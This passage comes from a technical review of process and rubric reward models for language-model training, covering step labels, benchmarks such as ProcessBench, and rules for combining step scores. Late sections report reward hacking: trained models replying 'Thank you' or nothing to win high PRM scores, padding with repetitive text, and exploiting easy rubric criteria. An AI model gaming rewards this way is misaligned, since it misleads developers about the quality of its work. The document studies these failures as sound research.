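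The assumptions fit written solutions poorly. The situation at any point in a solution is normally the whole text so far, so solutions that open differently never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole sequences, so the advantage disappears. The advantage could partly return if a model treats differently worded steps with the same content as the same situation.

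The guarantee also applies only to the total reward, whereas a PRM has to find mistakes in individual steps. Giving all the reward to the last step and none to the others matches the total for any outcome, without showing where a solution went wrong.

Jia and colleagues also study step labels that a program makes by sampling completions, such as the success rates of 0.875 and 0.125 for steps 3 and 4 of the rice answer. A developer could use those rates as the step scores, or could score the change in success rate from the previous step, which is −0.75 for step 4. They prove that rewarding the change (the advantage) leads to the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, whereas rewarding the success rates can lead to a worse one. The changes add up to the final outcome minus the chance of success at the start, while a sum of success rates counts the same chance of success again at every step.

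### When the signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches a less favourable conclusion about outcome labels. In this model, each step blurs the difference between a good and a bad situation, and at most a fraction η of the difference survives. To tell from outcomes alone whether step t of H was good or bad, with a total error rate of at most ε, the learner needs at least

(1 − ε)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

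outcomes, where Δ² measures how different the situations are immediately after the step. The requirement grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow.

With η = 0.9 and Δ² = 0.1, a million outcomes are enough to judge steps up to about 110 steps before the end. With η = 0.7, the limit is only 32 steps. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven steps, even when η is 0.9. Generating many continuations from the same point also has limited value, because their results are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of continuations is equivalent to at most ten independent ones.

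The two theories are compatible. Emadi notes that Jia and colleagues' coverage ratio grows exponentially with length in this setting, so their guarantee becomes too weak to be useful. The theories also concern different problems, since estimating a policy's average total doesn't require judging each step.

Emadi's result is less damaging to outcome labels than it seems, because the signal from an early step fades only when the step's effect on the outcome also fades. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and 100 steps remaining, a good early step can raise a 50% chance of success by at most about 0.08 percentage points, so a developer who cares only about final answers loses almost nothing by misjudging that step. In a calculation, by contrast, an early slip usually persists and makes the answer wrong, so little of the signal fades and outcomes remain informative.

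Step labels are most valuable when the reasoning matters for its own sake. Uesato and colleagues compared a system that learned only from answer checks with one that learned to imitate people's worked solutions. When each system gave the most common of its sampled answers, their error rates were similar (23.5% and 22.3%). But among right answers, the reasoning was faulty in 19.8% of cases for the system trained on answer checks and 11.4% for the one trained on worked solutions. The ranges for those two figures overlap substantially because the raters often disagreed, but the direction of the difference fits the theory.

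Emadi also considers labelling only some of the steps. If every step blurs the signal equally, evenly spaced labels work best for the hardest-to-judge step. A rater could therefore check a long solution at regular intervals, though the number of checks must still grow almost in proportion to the solution's length.

### Labels from people, samples and stronger models

*ProcessBench* (2025), a benchmark for PRMs, directly tests whether a reward model can find a mistake. Final-answer tests only show whether it chooses well. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of solutions by various language models to problems from four collections, listed here from easiest to hardest: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each solution's label identifies the first wrong step or marks the whole solution as correct.

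The F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often a model finds the first wrong step in faulty solutions and how often it accepts error-free ones, so a model that accepted every solution would score zero. *SPRM* (Bao, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4o found the first wrong step in 70.0% of the faulty GSM8K solutions and accepted 91.2% of the error-free ones, for an F1 of 79.2.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on different kinds of labels. The table gives each model's average F1 across the four collections.

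| Model | Source of its labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Sampled completions | 28.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 4B | Outcomes only | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | None (prompted as a judge) | 60.3 |
| SCAN, 4B | Sampled completions | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Sampled completions and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| TIPS, 4B | Outcomes only | 85.2 |

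The most useful comparison is between the two 7B models, which share a base model but learned from different solutions. The model trained on human labels had nearly twice the F1 of the one trained on sampled labels. The gap was much smaller on GSM8K (68.2 against 62.5) than on Omni-MATH (44.3 against 7.7). One would expect this if sampled labels penalize correct steps from which the model can't reach the right answer, which happens more often on hard problems.

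Gadetsky and colleagues cite *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) for the view that sampled labels can complement but not replace labels of whether a step is correct. The 72B model in the table comes from that project, and its score of 78.3 suggests that machine-made labels can be very good when a stronger model helps produce them. However, the 72B model is also about ten times as large as the one with human labels.

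The rest of the table shows how much the base model matters. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had no training as a reward model, beat the PRM trained on human labels. Qwen3 is newer and writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the older PRM gives a score directly, so the result doesn't make the labels worthless. F1 scores for different base models can't settle which labels are better.

### Step scores without step labels

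Fan and colleagues' own method, TIPS, trains a model to label steps using only outcome labels. The model reasons through a solution in writing, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. Reinforcement learning rewards it only when the verdict matches the known outcome. This also rewards careful checking of the steps, which makes a correct verdict more likely. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking from 60.3 to 85.2.

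The researchers support this explanation with a lower bound on how much the written thoughts reveal about the steps. The bound is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model reasons, minus an amount for errors in the verdicts and minus the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. This remaining uncertainty is small in mathematics, where sound steps almost guarantee a right answer. The thoughts were also essential to the improvement. The model gained 13.9 points with written reasoning, but a version that gave labels without writing anything first gained only 0.7.

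The method can fail when a model learns a shortcut. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept getting better at overall verdicts during training, while its step labels improved briefly and then got worse. The average gain in finding the first error was smaller for tool-using agents, at 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. Agents often fail because they omit a necessary action or gather too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

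Bao and colleagues also start from outcomes, but they divide credit for the outcome among the steps of a solution. Their method, SPRM, first trains a small model to predict success from numerical representations of all the steps. It then gradually changes a blank solution into the real one and credits each step with its share of the change in the prediction. The method is based on Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff according to each player's contribution. The usual Shapley calculation averages over every order in which the players could join. The steps of a solution have only one sensible order, and Bao and colleagues prove that each step's credit would then be the predicted value after it minus the value before it. They use the gradual change instead, partly to avoid depending on accurate predictions after every step.

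SPRM scored 60.0 on ProcessBench, 1.9 points below GPT-4o. A second part of its training signal is the success rate of other solutions that contain similar steps. This makes the labels more stable, but it could favour steps that are typical of easy problems, because solutions to those problems often succeed whatever the quality of the step.

Gadetsky and colleagues ran the cleanest test of what human labels add. They trained two PRMs from the same base model on the PRM800K solutions, one with the human labels and one with neither the labels nor the correct answers. To train the second, they inserted a plus after each step before a supposed first mistake and a minus after the mistake, then measured the probability that a language model assigned to those marks. They did this for several solutions at once, so that the earlier ones served as examples for the later ones. The PRM learned to choose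 the mistake positions for which the language model assigned the marks the highest probability.

When each PRM chose the best of eight solutions, the one with human labels was right 60.0% of the time and the one without them 60.1%. This test was not sensitive enough to show that the 800,000 human labels made no difference. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs with very different training, and all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, although at least one of the eight solutions was right for 69.1% of the problems. The lead of Lightman and colleagues' PRM over the alternatives grew with the number of solutions, so choosing among eight may be too easy to show the value of better labels.

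Fan and colleagues' results show the same insensitivity. Training with TIPS improved Qwen3-4B-Thinking by 25 points at finding mistakes but by only half a point at choosing among eight solutions, from 72.8% to 73.3%. A reward model can rank solutions well without locating the exact errors in the bad ones. The two PRMs that Gadetsky and colleagues trained differed more when used to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, where the one trained on human labels was more prone to reward hacking.

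## Fine-grained labels and preferences for open-ended answers

Most requests to a chat assistant have no final answer that a program can check, so both step labels and whole-answer labels depend on somebody's judgment. Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two in this setting. They trained a set of reward models on errors that people marked in answers, and a single reward model on the same people's preferences between whole answers. They then trained the same language model separately with each.

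### Six minutes of marking or six minutes of comparing

The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions using a few Wikipedia passages. The language model, T5-large, first learned from 1,000 human-written answers. Fifteen workers, selected from about 70 who took a qualification test, then gave feedback on its answers to 2,853 other questions.

For the fine-grained labels, a worker read one answer, highlighted its errors and noted any missing information. For the preferences, a worker read four answers to the same question and compared all six pairs, with ties allowed. Each task took about six minutes per question, so the two sets of labels cost about the same. Workers saw a human-written reference answer in both tasks, which makes omissions easier to notice than in ordinary use.

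Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, so the researchers applied each mark to the whole sub-sentence or sentence containing it. Two workers then agreed 83% of the time on whether a sub-sentence was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete. Much of this agreement is due to chance. About 75% of the answers were incomplete, so two workers guessing in that proportion would agree on completeness 62.5% of the time, which puts κ at about 0.6. Wu and colleagues report that agreement was lower on preferences. If they compared raw percentages, the option of a tie explains part of that difference.

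### A weighted sum of three rewards

During reinforcement learning, each sub-sentence earned +1 or −1 for relevance, each sentence earned +1 or −1 for factual accuracy, and the whole answer earned a completeness score. The total was

0.3 × relevance + 0.5 × facts + 0.3 × completeness.

Suppose an answer has five sub-sentences, one of them irrelevant, and three sentences, one of them false. Relevance and factuality together contribute 0.3 × (4 − 1) + 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 1.4 to the reward.

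The weights also determine whether an extra sentence raises the total. Under the standard weights, a true but irrelevant sentence that consists of a single sub-sentence loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, so it adds 0.2. With a relevance weight of 0.4 it would add 0.1, and with a weight of 0.2 it would add 0.3. As these totals would suggest, models trained with the higher relevance weight wrote answers about a quarter shorter than those trained with the standard weights, and models trained with the lower one wrote answers about a tenth longer.

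The table shows what these changes did to quality, as measured by the fine-grained reward models themselves.

| Reward used in training | Sub-sentences free of relevance errors | Sentences free of factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
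| Fine-grained, relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

Only the middle setting beats preference training on all three measures. Wu and colleagues found it by trying many combinations and choosing one with which all three rewards rose during training. Preference training has no such setting to adjust, because the workers weigh relevance against completeness each time they choose an answer.

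### Fewer errors, but similar overall verdicts

People then evaluated the systems' answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained system made fewer errors of both highlighted kinds than the preference-trained one. Preference training had reduced factual errors but made irrelevance, repetition and incoherence more common. The fine-grained system's answer was more complete for 19.5% of the questions and less complete for 9.5%, with the rest tied.

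These measures favour the fine-grained system, because the workers were looking for the same kinds of error that its reward models had learned to detect. When the same workers judged overall quality, they rated its answer better for 30.5% of the questions, worse for 24.5%, and equal for 45%. That is 61 wins against 49, and coin tosses would produce a gap at least that large in 110 questions about 29% of the time. The fine-grained labels clearly reduced the errors they described, but the evidence that they produced answers people preferred is weak, though the other system should also have had an advantage on overall preference.

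The preference reward model was a weak baseline, predicting only 57.2% of held-out preferences correctly, when guessing would get 50%. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of its own comparisons correctly, and Wu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that whole-answer judgments are more ambiguous. But a program generated the completeness comparisons by checking how much of the information in a worker's corrected answer each candidate contained, so they lacked the inconsistency that arises when people choose between answers.

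### Location, categories or weights

The gain could have come from knowing where an error is, from separating kinds of error, or from tuning the weights. A second experiment by Wu and colleagues isolates the effect of location. It scored only toxicity, using an automatic classifier called Perspective. One system received a single reward for its whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. Like progress ratings, these rewards add up to the overall change from start to finish, so their total depends only on the final text, as the single reward does. The systems differed in when they received it. Toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced more fluent text.

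Giving rewards sentence by sentence can therefore make reinforcement learning more efficient even when the total reward doesn't change. But the texts were at most 48 tokens long (a few dozen words), and nobody labelled individual sentences. The sentence rewards came from applying a whole-text scorer to the text as it grew. A developer with a good holistic reward model could try this without collecting any step labels.

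The evidence for using separate categories comes from removing one reward at a time in the question-answering task. Without the relevance reward, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts from the passages. Without the factual reward, answers were direct but contained many made-up details. Each reward limited the excesses that the others led to, which is why the weights mattered so much.

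Two further experiments would help separate these explanations. Workers could score whole answers on the same three categories, or mark errors without saying what kind they were. The current results are better evidence for the benefit of categories and tuned weights than for the benefit of marking where errors occur.

### Using marks to rewrite answers

Human labels on parts of an answer can improve a model even if no one adds them up. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked four people to compare pairs of long answers, highlight passages they liked or disliked in each, and select reasons from a list. The complete task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. Careful reading probably took most of the time in both cases.

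People marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per answer and only 0.5 liked ones, whereas Knox and Stone found that people training game-playing agents gave more praise than criticism. People agreed moderately on the comparisons (κ = 0.47) but hardly at all on exact passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that people had not been asked to mark everything, so one person might well have endorsed another's marks. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the number of marks is a poor measure of an answer's quality.

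The researchers gave the marks to the model that had written the answers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and had it fix one disliked passage at a time. They then trained the model to prefer each new version to the one before it. Four people judged the results, and the researchers converted their judgments to scores on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

| Training data | Elo score from human judges |
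|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Human preferences between two answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with one fix | 1525 |
| Original answer and fully rewritten version | 1612 |
| Every successive pair of versions | 1634 |

The lead of 169 points over ordinary preferences implies winning about 73% of comparisons. This estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points. Dividing the rewrite into steps added little, since the full rewrite did almost as well.

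This experiment differs from Wu and colleagues' comparison of reward models because the rewriting method gave the model new and probably better text to learn from, while the preference method could only rank answers the model had already written. The marks were useful as instructions, but it isn't clear whether their location or the stated reason mattered more. CH-Wang and colleagues suspect that some intermediate versions were worse than the originals, because fixing one passage can make it inconsistent with the rest.

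### Rubric rewards

A rubric reward divides the standard for a good answer into parts, instead of dividing the answer. For each question, a person or a language model writes a list of criteria. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer meets each one, and a formula combines the verdicts:

reward = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. As with the checklists in medical examinations, omissions cost points and padding usually earns nothing.

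An example in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) concerns the dose of sodium bicarbonate for a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric has two essential criteria (each weighted 1.0 in training), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total weight of 5.3.

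An answer that says only "about 150 units" meets the essential criterion on dose and avoids the pitfall, so it scores 1.9 / 5.3 = 0.36. One that recommends all 780 units at once is dangerous, but it could still earn credit for the formula, the calculation and the use of the patient's data, giving it a higher score of 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that this makes reward hacking possible, because a system can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones.

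Gunjal and colleagues compared this weighted sum with two kinds of overall score from an AI judge, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The judge saw the criteria for one kind but not for the other. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions with each reward. The score given with criteria produced the best results overall, ahead of the weighted sum. It beat the score given without criteria by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations, and by 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

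The gain on HealthBench probably overstates the improvement, because that benchmark also grades answers with rubrics. The smaller gain on the science test is better evidence, because that test has right answers. Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit came from giving the judge more information. Each reward in the table is a single score.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
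|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Explicit criteria helped, but nothing in these trials suggests that adding up separate verdicts was the reason. Labelling the criteria by importance didn't help. The score was 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without.

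### Better criteria and correlated criteria

A bad rubric can make a judge less accurate than having no rubric. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o choose the better answer in each of 350 difficult pairs. It was right 55.6% of the time without a rubric and 42.9% with criteria it had written from the question alone. Tied totals may partly explain why accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing, since the formula selects an answer only if its total is higher.

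Their method, recursive rubric decomposition, starts by showing the rubric writer eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, the writer splits it into narrower ones. The method then discards criteria that overlap with others or that favour a weaker model's answers over a stronger model's. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

| Criteria and weights | Difficult pairs | Human preferences |
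|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Recursive, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Recursive, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| Recursive, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3% | 73.7% |

Most of the improvement on the difficult pairs came from seeing sample answers before writing criteria, and the improvement depended on which samples the writer saw. Accuracy with equal weights was 70.0% when half of the eight samples came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It fell to 57.4%, barely better than with no rubric, when all eight came from GPT-4o.

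The adjusted weights reduce the influence of criteria that tend to give the same verdict. Shen and colleagues justify them with an upper limit on the chance that the weighted total picks the wrong answer. With m equally weighted criteria, each with an average verdict of μ in the right direction, noise variance σ² and correlation ρ between their errors, the limit becomes

exp(−mμ² / (2σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ))).

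Suppose each criterion favors the better answer 65% of the time, so μ = 0.3 when judgments count as +1 or −1. Going from 7 independent criteria to 20 lowers the limit on the error rate from 71% to 37%. If ρ = 0.2, the limit falls only from 85% to 81%. These are loose limits, not predicted error rates, but they show that a longer rubric may add little when its criteria share errors.

Criteria with equal weights can still affect the total score unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers judges that score each criterion between 0 and 1. If a judge typically gives 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another, meeting the first raises the total by 0.8 and meeting the second by only 0.2, so the first in effect has four times the weight.

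Shen and colleagues also used their rubrics to train two small models. Training raised the reward by up to 160%, compared with 10% to 20% with earlier rubrics, but this shows only that the models learned to satisfy the judge used in training. The models also improved on separate benchmarks, which is more convincing. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models trained to satisfy a checklist sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself.

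### AI raters scoring by part or as a whole

Two studies from 2026 compared part-by-part and overall scoring by AI raters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used 250 outputs that three human experts had rated for instruction following. The experts gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5 and a yes or no for each requirement. The table gives the correlation (τ) between AI and human ratings of the same type.

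| How the AI rater scored | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| All requirements in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Each requirement in a separate request | 0.464 | 0.445 |

Overall scoring matched people's judgments best, but most of the gap disappeared when the AI rater considered each requirement separately. When it answered them all at once, it was strongly biased towards "yes". The low figure of 0.167 is therefore mainly evidence against asking an AI rater for many verdicts at once. On school essays, the better method varied with the essay question and the criterion.

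Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked AI judges whether a reference answer fully supported, partly supported or did not support another answer. On questions from ASQA, which Wu and colleagues also used, judging the answer as a whole was 7.25 to 15.5 percentage points more accurate than checking its claims one by one. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are common misconceptions, checking claims was 0.5 to 3.25 points more accurate, though the difference was clear for only two of the four judges.

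In the ASQA test, an answer that left out half of the reference counted as only partly supported, even if every claim it made was true. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of these incomplete answers when it judged them by listing their claims, because such a list doesn't show what is missing. When it instead listed the claims in the reference and checked whether the answer covered each one, its accuracy across all the ASQA answers was 93%, compared with 72% for holistic judging.

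Zhang had made the incomplete answers by cutting the list of correct answers in half, and had copied the complete answers exactly from the reference. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the incomplete ones seemed good enough to count as supported. Measured against those labels, all three judges did better when they checked the answer's claims than when they judged the answer as a whole, though only by one or two answers. They did worst when they checked the reference's claims. The best way to divide the judgment depended on whether an omission counted as a fault.

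Dividing a judgment can also make AI judges agree more. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had three judges rank 16 models on Portuguese conversations. The judges agreed on as few as 7 of the 16 positions when they gave overall scores, but on 14 when they used yes-or-no criteria, and on all 16 after the researchers filtered out unhelpful criteria. Some of this agreement may come from a shared bias, though, because each judge assessed all of an answer's criteria in one request, the format that made Huynh and colleagues' raters lean towards "yes".

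### What applies to human raters

Zhang's result about omissions should also apply to human raters, because it follows from what the rater is told to list. Whoever gives the verdicts, correlated criteria affect the total in the same way, and easy criteria can still make up for critical ones.

The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over to human raters. An AI rater can start afresh for each criterion, but a person remembers the answer and their earlier verdicts. The nearest human equivalent would be to give each criterion to a different person, but then several people would have to read each answer. Judging an answer on twenty criteria is little work for an AI, but it would tire a person or take up time that could go to other answers. The AI results also don't show whether people should see a rubric before giving one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues' judge did best with that method,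 but workers in Cornelius and Lyness's study gave their worst ratings of whole jobs after rating the separate tasks.

Huynh and colleagues' data include a direct comparison of the two methods in people. The experts' overall scores correlated at only τ = 0.534 with the share of requirements that the same experts said each output had met. Leaving ties aside, the two methods ordered about three in four pairs of outputs the same way. Huynh and colleagues suspect the correlation is low partly because the share weights all requirements equally, when some matter more than others. The data include no outside measure of quality, so they can't show which order was better, but reward models trained on the two orders would learn noticeably different preferences.

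## Sums, means, products and minimums as rewards

Suppose raters correctly score every step of two answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The five steps of answer A get 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the three steps of answer B get 0.8 each. Which answer ranks higher still depends on the formula used to combine the scores.

| Combination rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.7 | 2.4 | A |
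| Mean | 0.74 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.51 | B |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 | B |

If the answers are lists of museums to visit, A is probably better, because one bad suggestion doesn't spoil four excellent ones. If they are proofs, A almost certainly fails at its last step, while B has about an even chance of being sound.

### What each rule assumes

A sum assumes that each step contributes a fixed amount, regardless of the other steps. A mean assumes that an answer is as good as its typical step, however many steps it has. A product treats the scores as probabilities. If each score is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product is the chance that the whole answer is right. A minimum assumes that an answer is as good as its worst step, so five terrible steps are no worse than one.

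The rules also respond differently when someone writes the same answer in another way. The table starts from answer B.

| Rule | As written | One step split into two, scoring 0.8 each | One step split into two, scoring 0.89 each | A line of filler added, scoring 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.40 | 3.20 | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
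| Minimum | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The sum rises every time a step is split. The product stays the same if the scores are probabilities, because two half-steps that are each 89% likely to be right are together about 80% likely to be right. If raters give each half the same 0.8 as the original step, the product falls, which penalises detailed writing. Filler can raise the mean, and two filler lines with perfect scores would lift answer A's mean to 0.81, above B's. Splitting all three steps into halves that score 0.89 would raise the minimum to 0.89, although the minimum appears unaffected here.

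Sums and products are more closely related than they appear in the table. *MM-PRM* (2025) lists several rules for combining step scores, including the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities, which equals the logarithm of their product. By that rule, A gets −2.72 and B gets −0.67, so B wins. Another listed rule adds up log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which gives A 6.59 and B 4.16, so A wins. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total under the first rule. Log-odds are positive for any step that is more likely right than wrong, so under the second rule even filler steps can raise the total.

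### Ranking finished answers

When developers only choose among finished answers, the combination rule has usually had little effect on accuracy. Lightman and colleagues compared products with minimums in an appendix. Their PRM predicted separate probabilities that a step was positive, neutral or negative, so they also had to decide whether to count the neutral probability towards a step's score. The table shows how often each version chose a correct answer from 1,860 solutions.

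| Treatment of neutral labels | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst versions differ by four problems out of 500. Lightman and colleagues noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps.

*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules and found the mean slightly ahead of the minimum. The maximum did badly because a single good step can't make up for an error elsewhere. It still adopted the minimum, because one error invalidates a proof. *Grounding the Score* (2026), on problems with images, used the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, which removes the penalty a plain product puts on longer solutions. The gains from choosing among eight answers held up under most of the alternatives, including one that measured how far a solution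 got before its first error.

Two rules for combining step scores can be similarly accurate but often choose different solutions. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) applied different rules to the same step scores for pools of 32 solutions. With a PRM from Alibaba's Qwen team, the product and the geometric mean each chose a right answer to 447 of 500 GSM8K problems. On 500 MATH problems, the product chose a right answer to 372 and the geometric mean to 369. But they chose different solutions to 121 of the GSM8K problems and 216 of the MATH problems. Usually both solutions reached the right answer, so checking only the answers would not show that the solutions differed.

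Zheng also deleted a step from one solution in each pool, rescored it and checked whether the choice changed. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, so it tends to raise a product. If answer B lost a step, its product would rise from 0.51 to 0.64 while its geometric mean stayed at 0.8. Across seven PRMs and two sets of problems, the choice changed an average of 9.6 percentage points more often under the product than under the geometric mean. The gap was about 10 points against the minimum and 13 against the score of the last step alone. For the Qwen PRM, the difference from the geometric mean was one or two points and may have been due to chance.

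The best rule also depends on what the step scores mean. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that products and minimums suited PRMs trained on human labels of correctness. The last step's score worked better for PRMs trained on sampled completions, whose scores estimate the chance of eventual success. Suppose that chance is 0.5 after each of the first three steps and 1 after the fourth. The last score correctly indicates success, but the product is 0.125 because it counts the same early uncertainty three times.

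None of these ranking tests included a plain sum of step scores. They also used answers from models that had no chance to adapt to the rule, whereas models trained with reinforcement learning do adapt to it.

### Training on a sum and on a minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in reinforcement learning. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human step labels and used its scores as rewards for three Qwen base models. The PRM was good for its time, with an average F1 of 57.5 on ProcessBench.

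Reinforcement learning credits each step with a return, which normally adds up the rewards from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ is the discount factor. Cheng and colleagues replaced this with the lowest score from step t onwards. Steps after the worst one get a return of zero, because they no longer affect the minimum. The table applies both rules to a nine-step response from their training, with γ = 1 and without the baseline that training normally subtracts.

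| Step | PRM score | Summed return | Minimum-based return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

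Cheng and colleagues considered these scores reasonable, since the negative ones fall on incorrect steps. But summing them produces a misleading training signal. Step 4 is sound, yet its summed return is negative because of the mistakes that follow. The thinking steps precede the same mistakes, but their returns stay positive because their own scores are high. Training on the sum therefore makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. The response would have scored higher without its solution, because the three thinking steps alone add up to 2.71.

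Standard training software adds up rewards, so Cheng and colleagues kept the addition and transformed the scores instead:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T).

The fraction is a softmax, a set of weights that add up to 1. The lowest scores get the largest weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step's weight approaches 1 and the total approaches the minimum. At T = 0.1, the value they used in training, the worst step in the example gets 82% of the weight and the transformed scores add up to −0.66, close to the minimum of −0.70.

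With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Adding automatic answer checks for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached a given accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% as many steps as training on answer checks.

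However, the minimum only delayed reward hacking. At step 270, the PRM's scores rose while accuracy fell sharply. The model had learned to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing, and the PRM scored these replies highly. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Checking the answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept the main run stable and gave the best results.

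| Base model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only (minimum) | PRM (minimum) and 10% answer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

These are averages for the best version saved during each run, so the PRM-only column leaves out the damage from reward hacking later in training. The largest lead, 53.3 against 48.3, comes almost entirely from AMC23, a test of 40 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the average lead is about 0.6 points. Still, the mixture did best with all three base models.

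Answer checks don't guarantee stable training either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct, and training collapsed a few steps later, at step 365.

### Whether the sum or the PRM is to blame

Cheng and colleagues call summation the main cause of the hacking. Replacing the sum with a minimum, while keeping the same PRM, delayed the failure from training step 25 to step 270. But this change also made the rewards smaller, because a minimum stays within the range of a single score while a sum can grow with every reasoning step. Larger rewards cause larger updates, and Cheng and colleagues count the limited range among the advantages of their method. Training on a mean, or on a scaled-down sum, would show how much of the improvement comes from the range alone.

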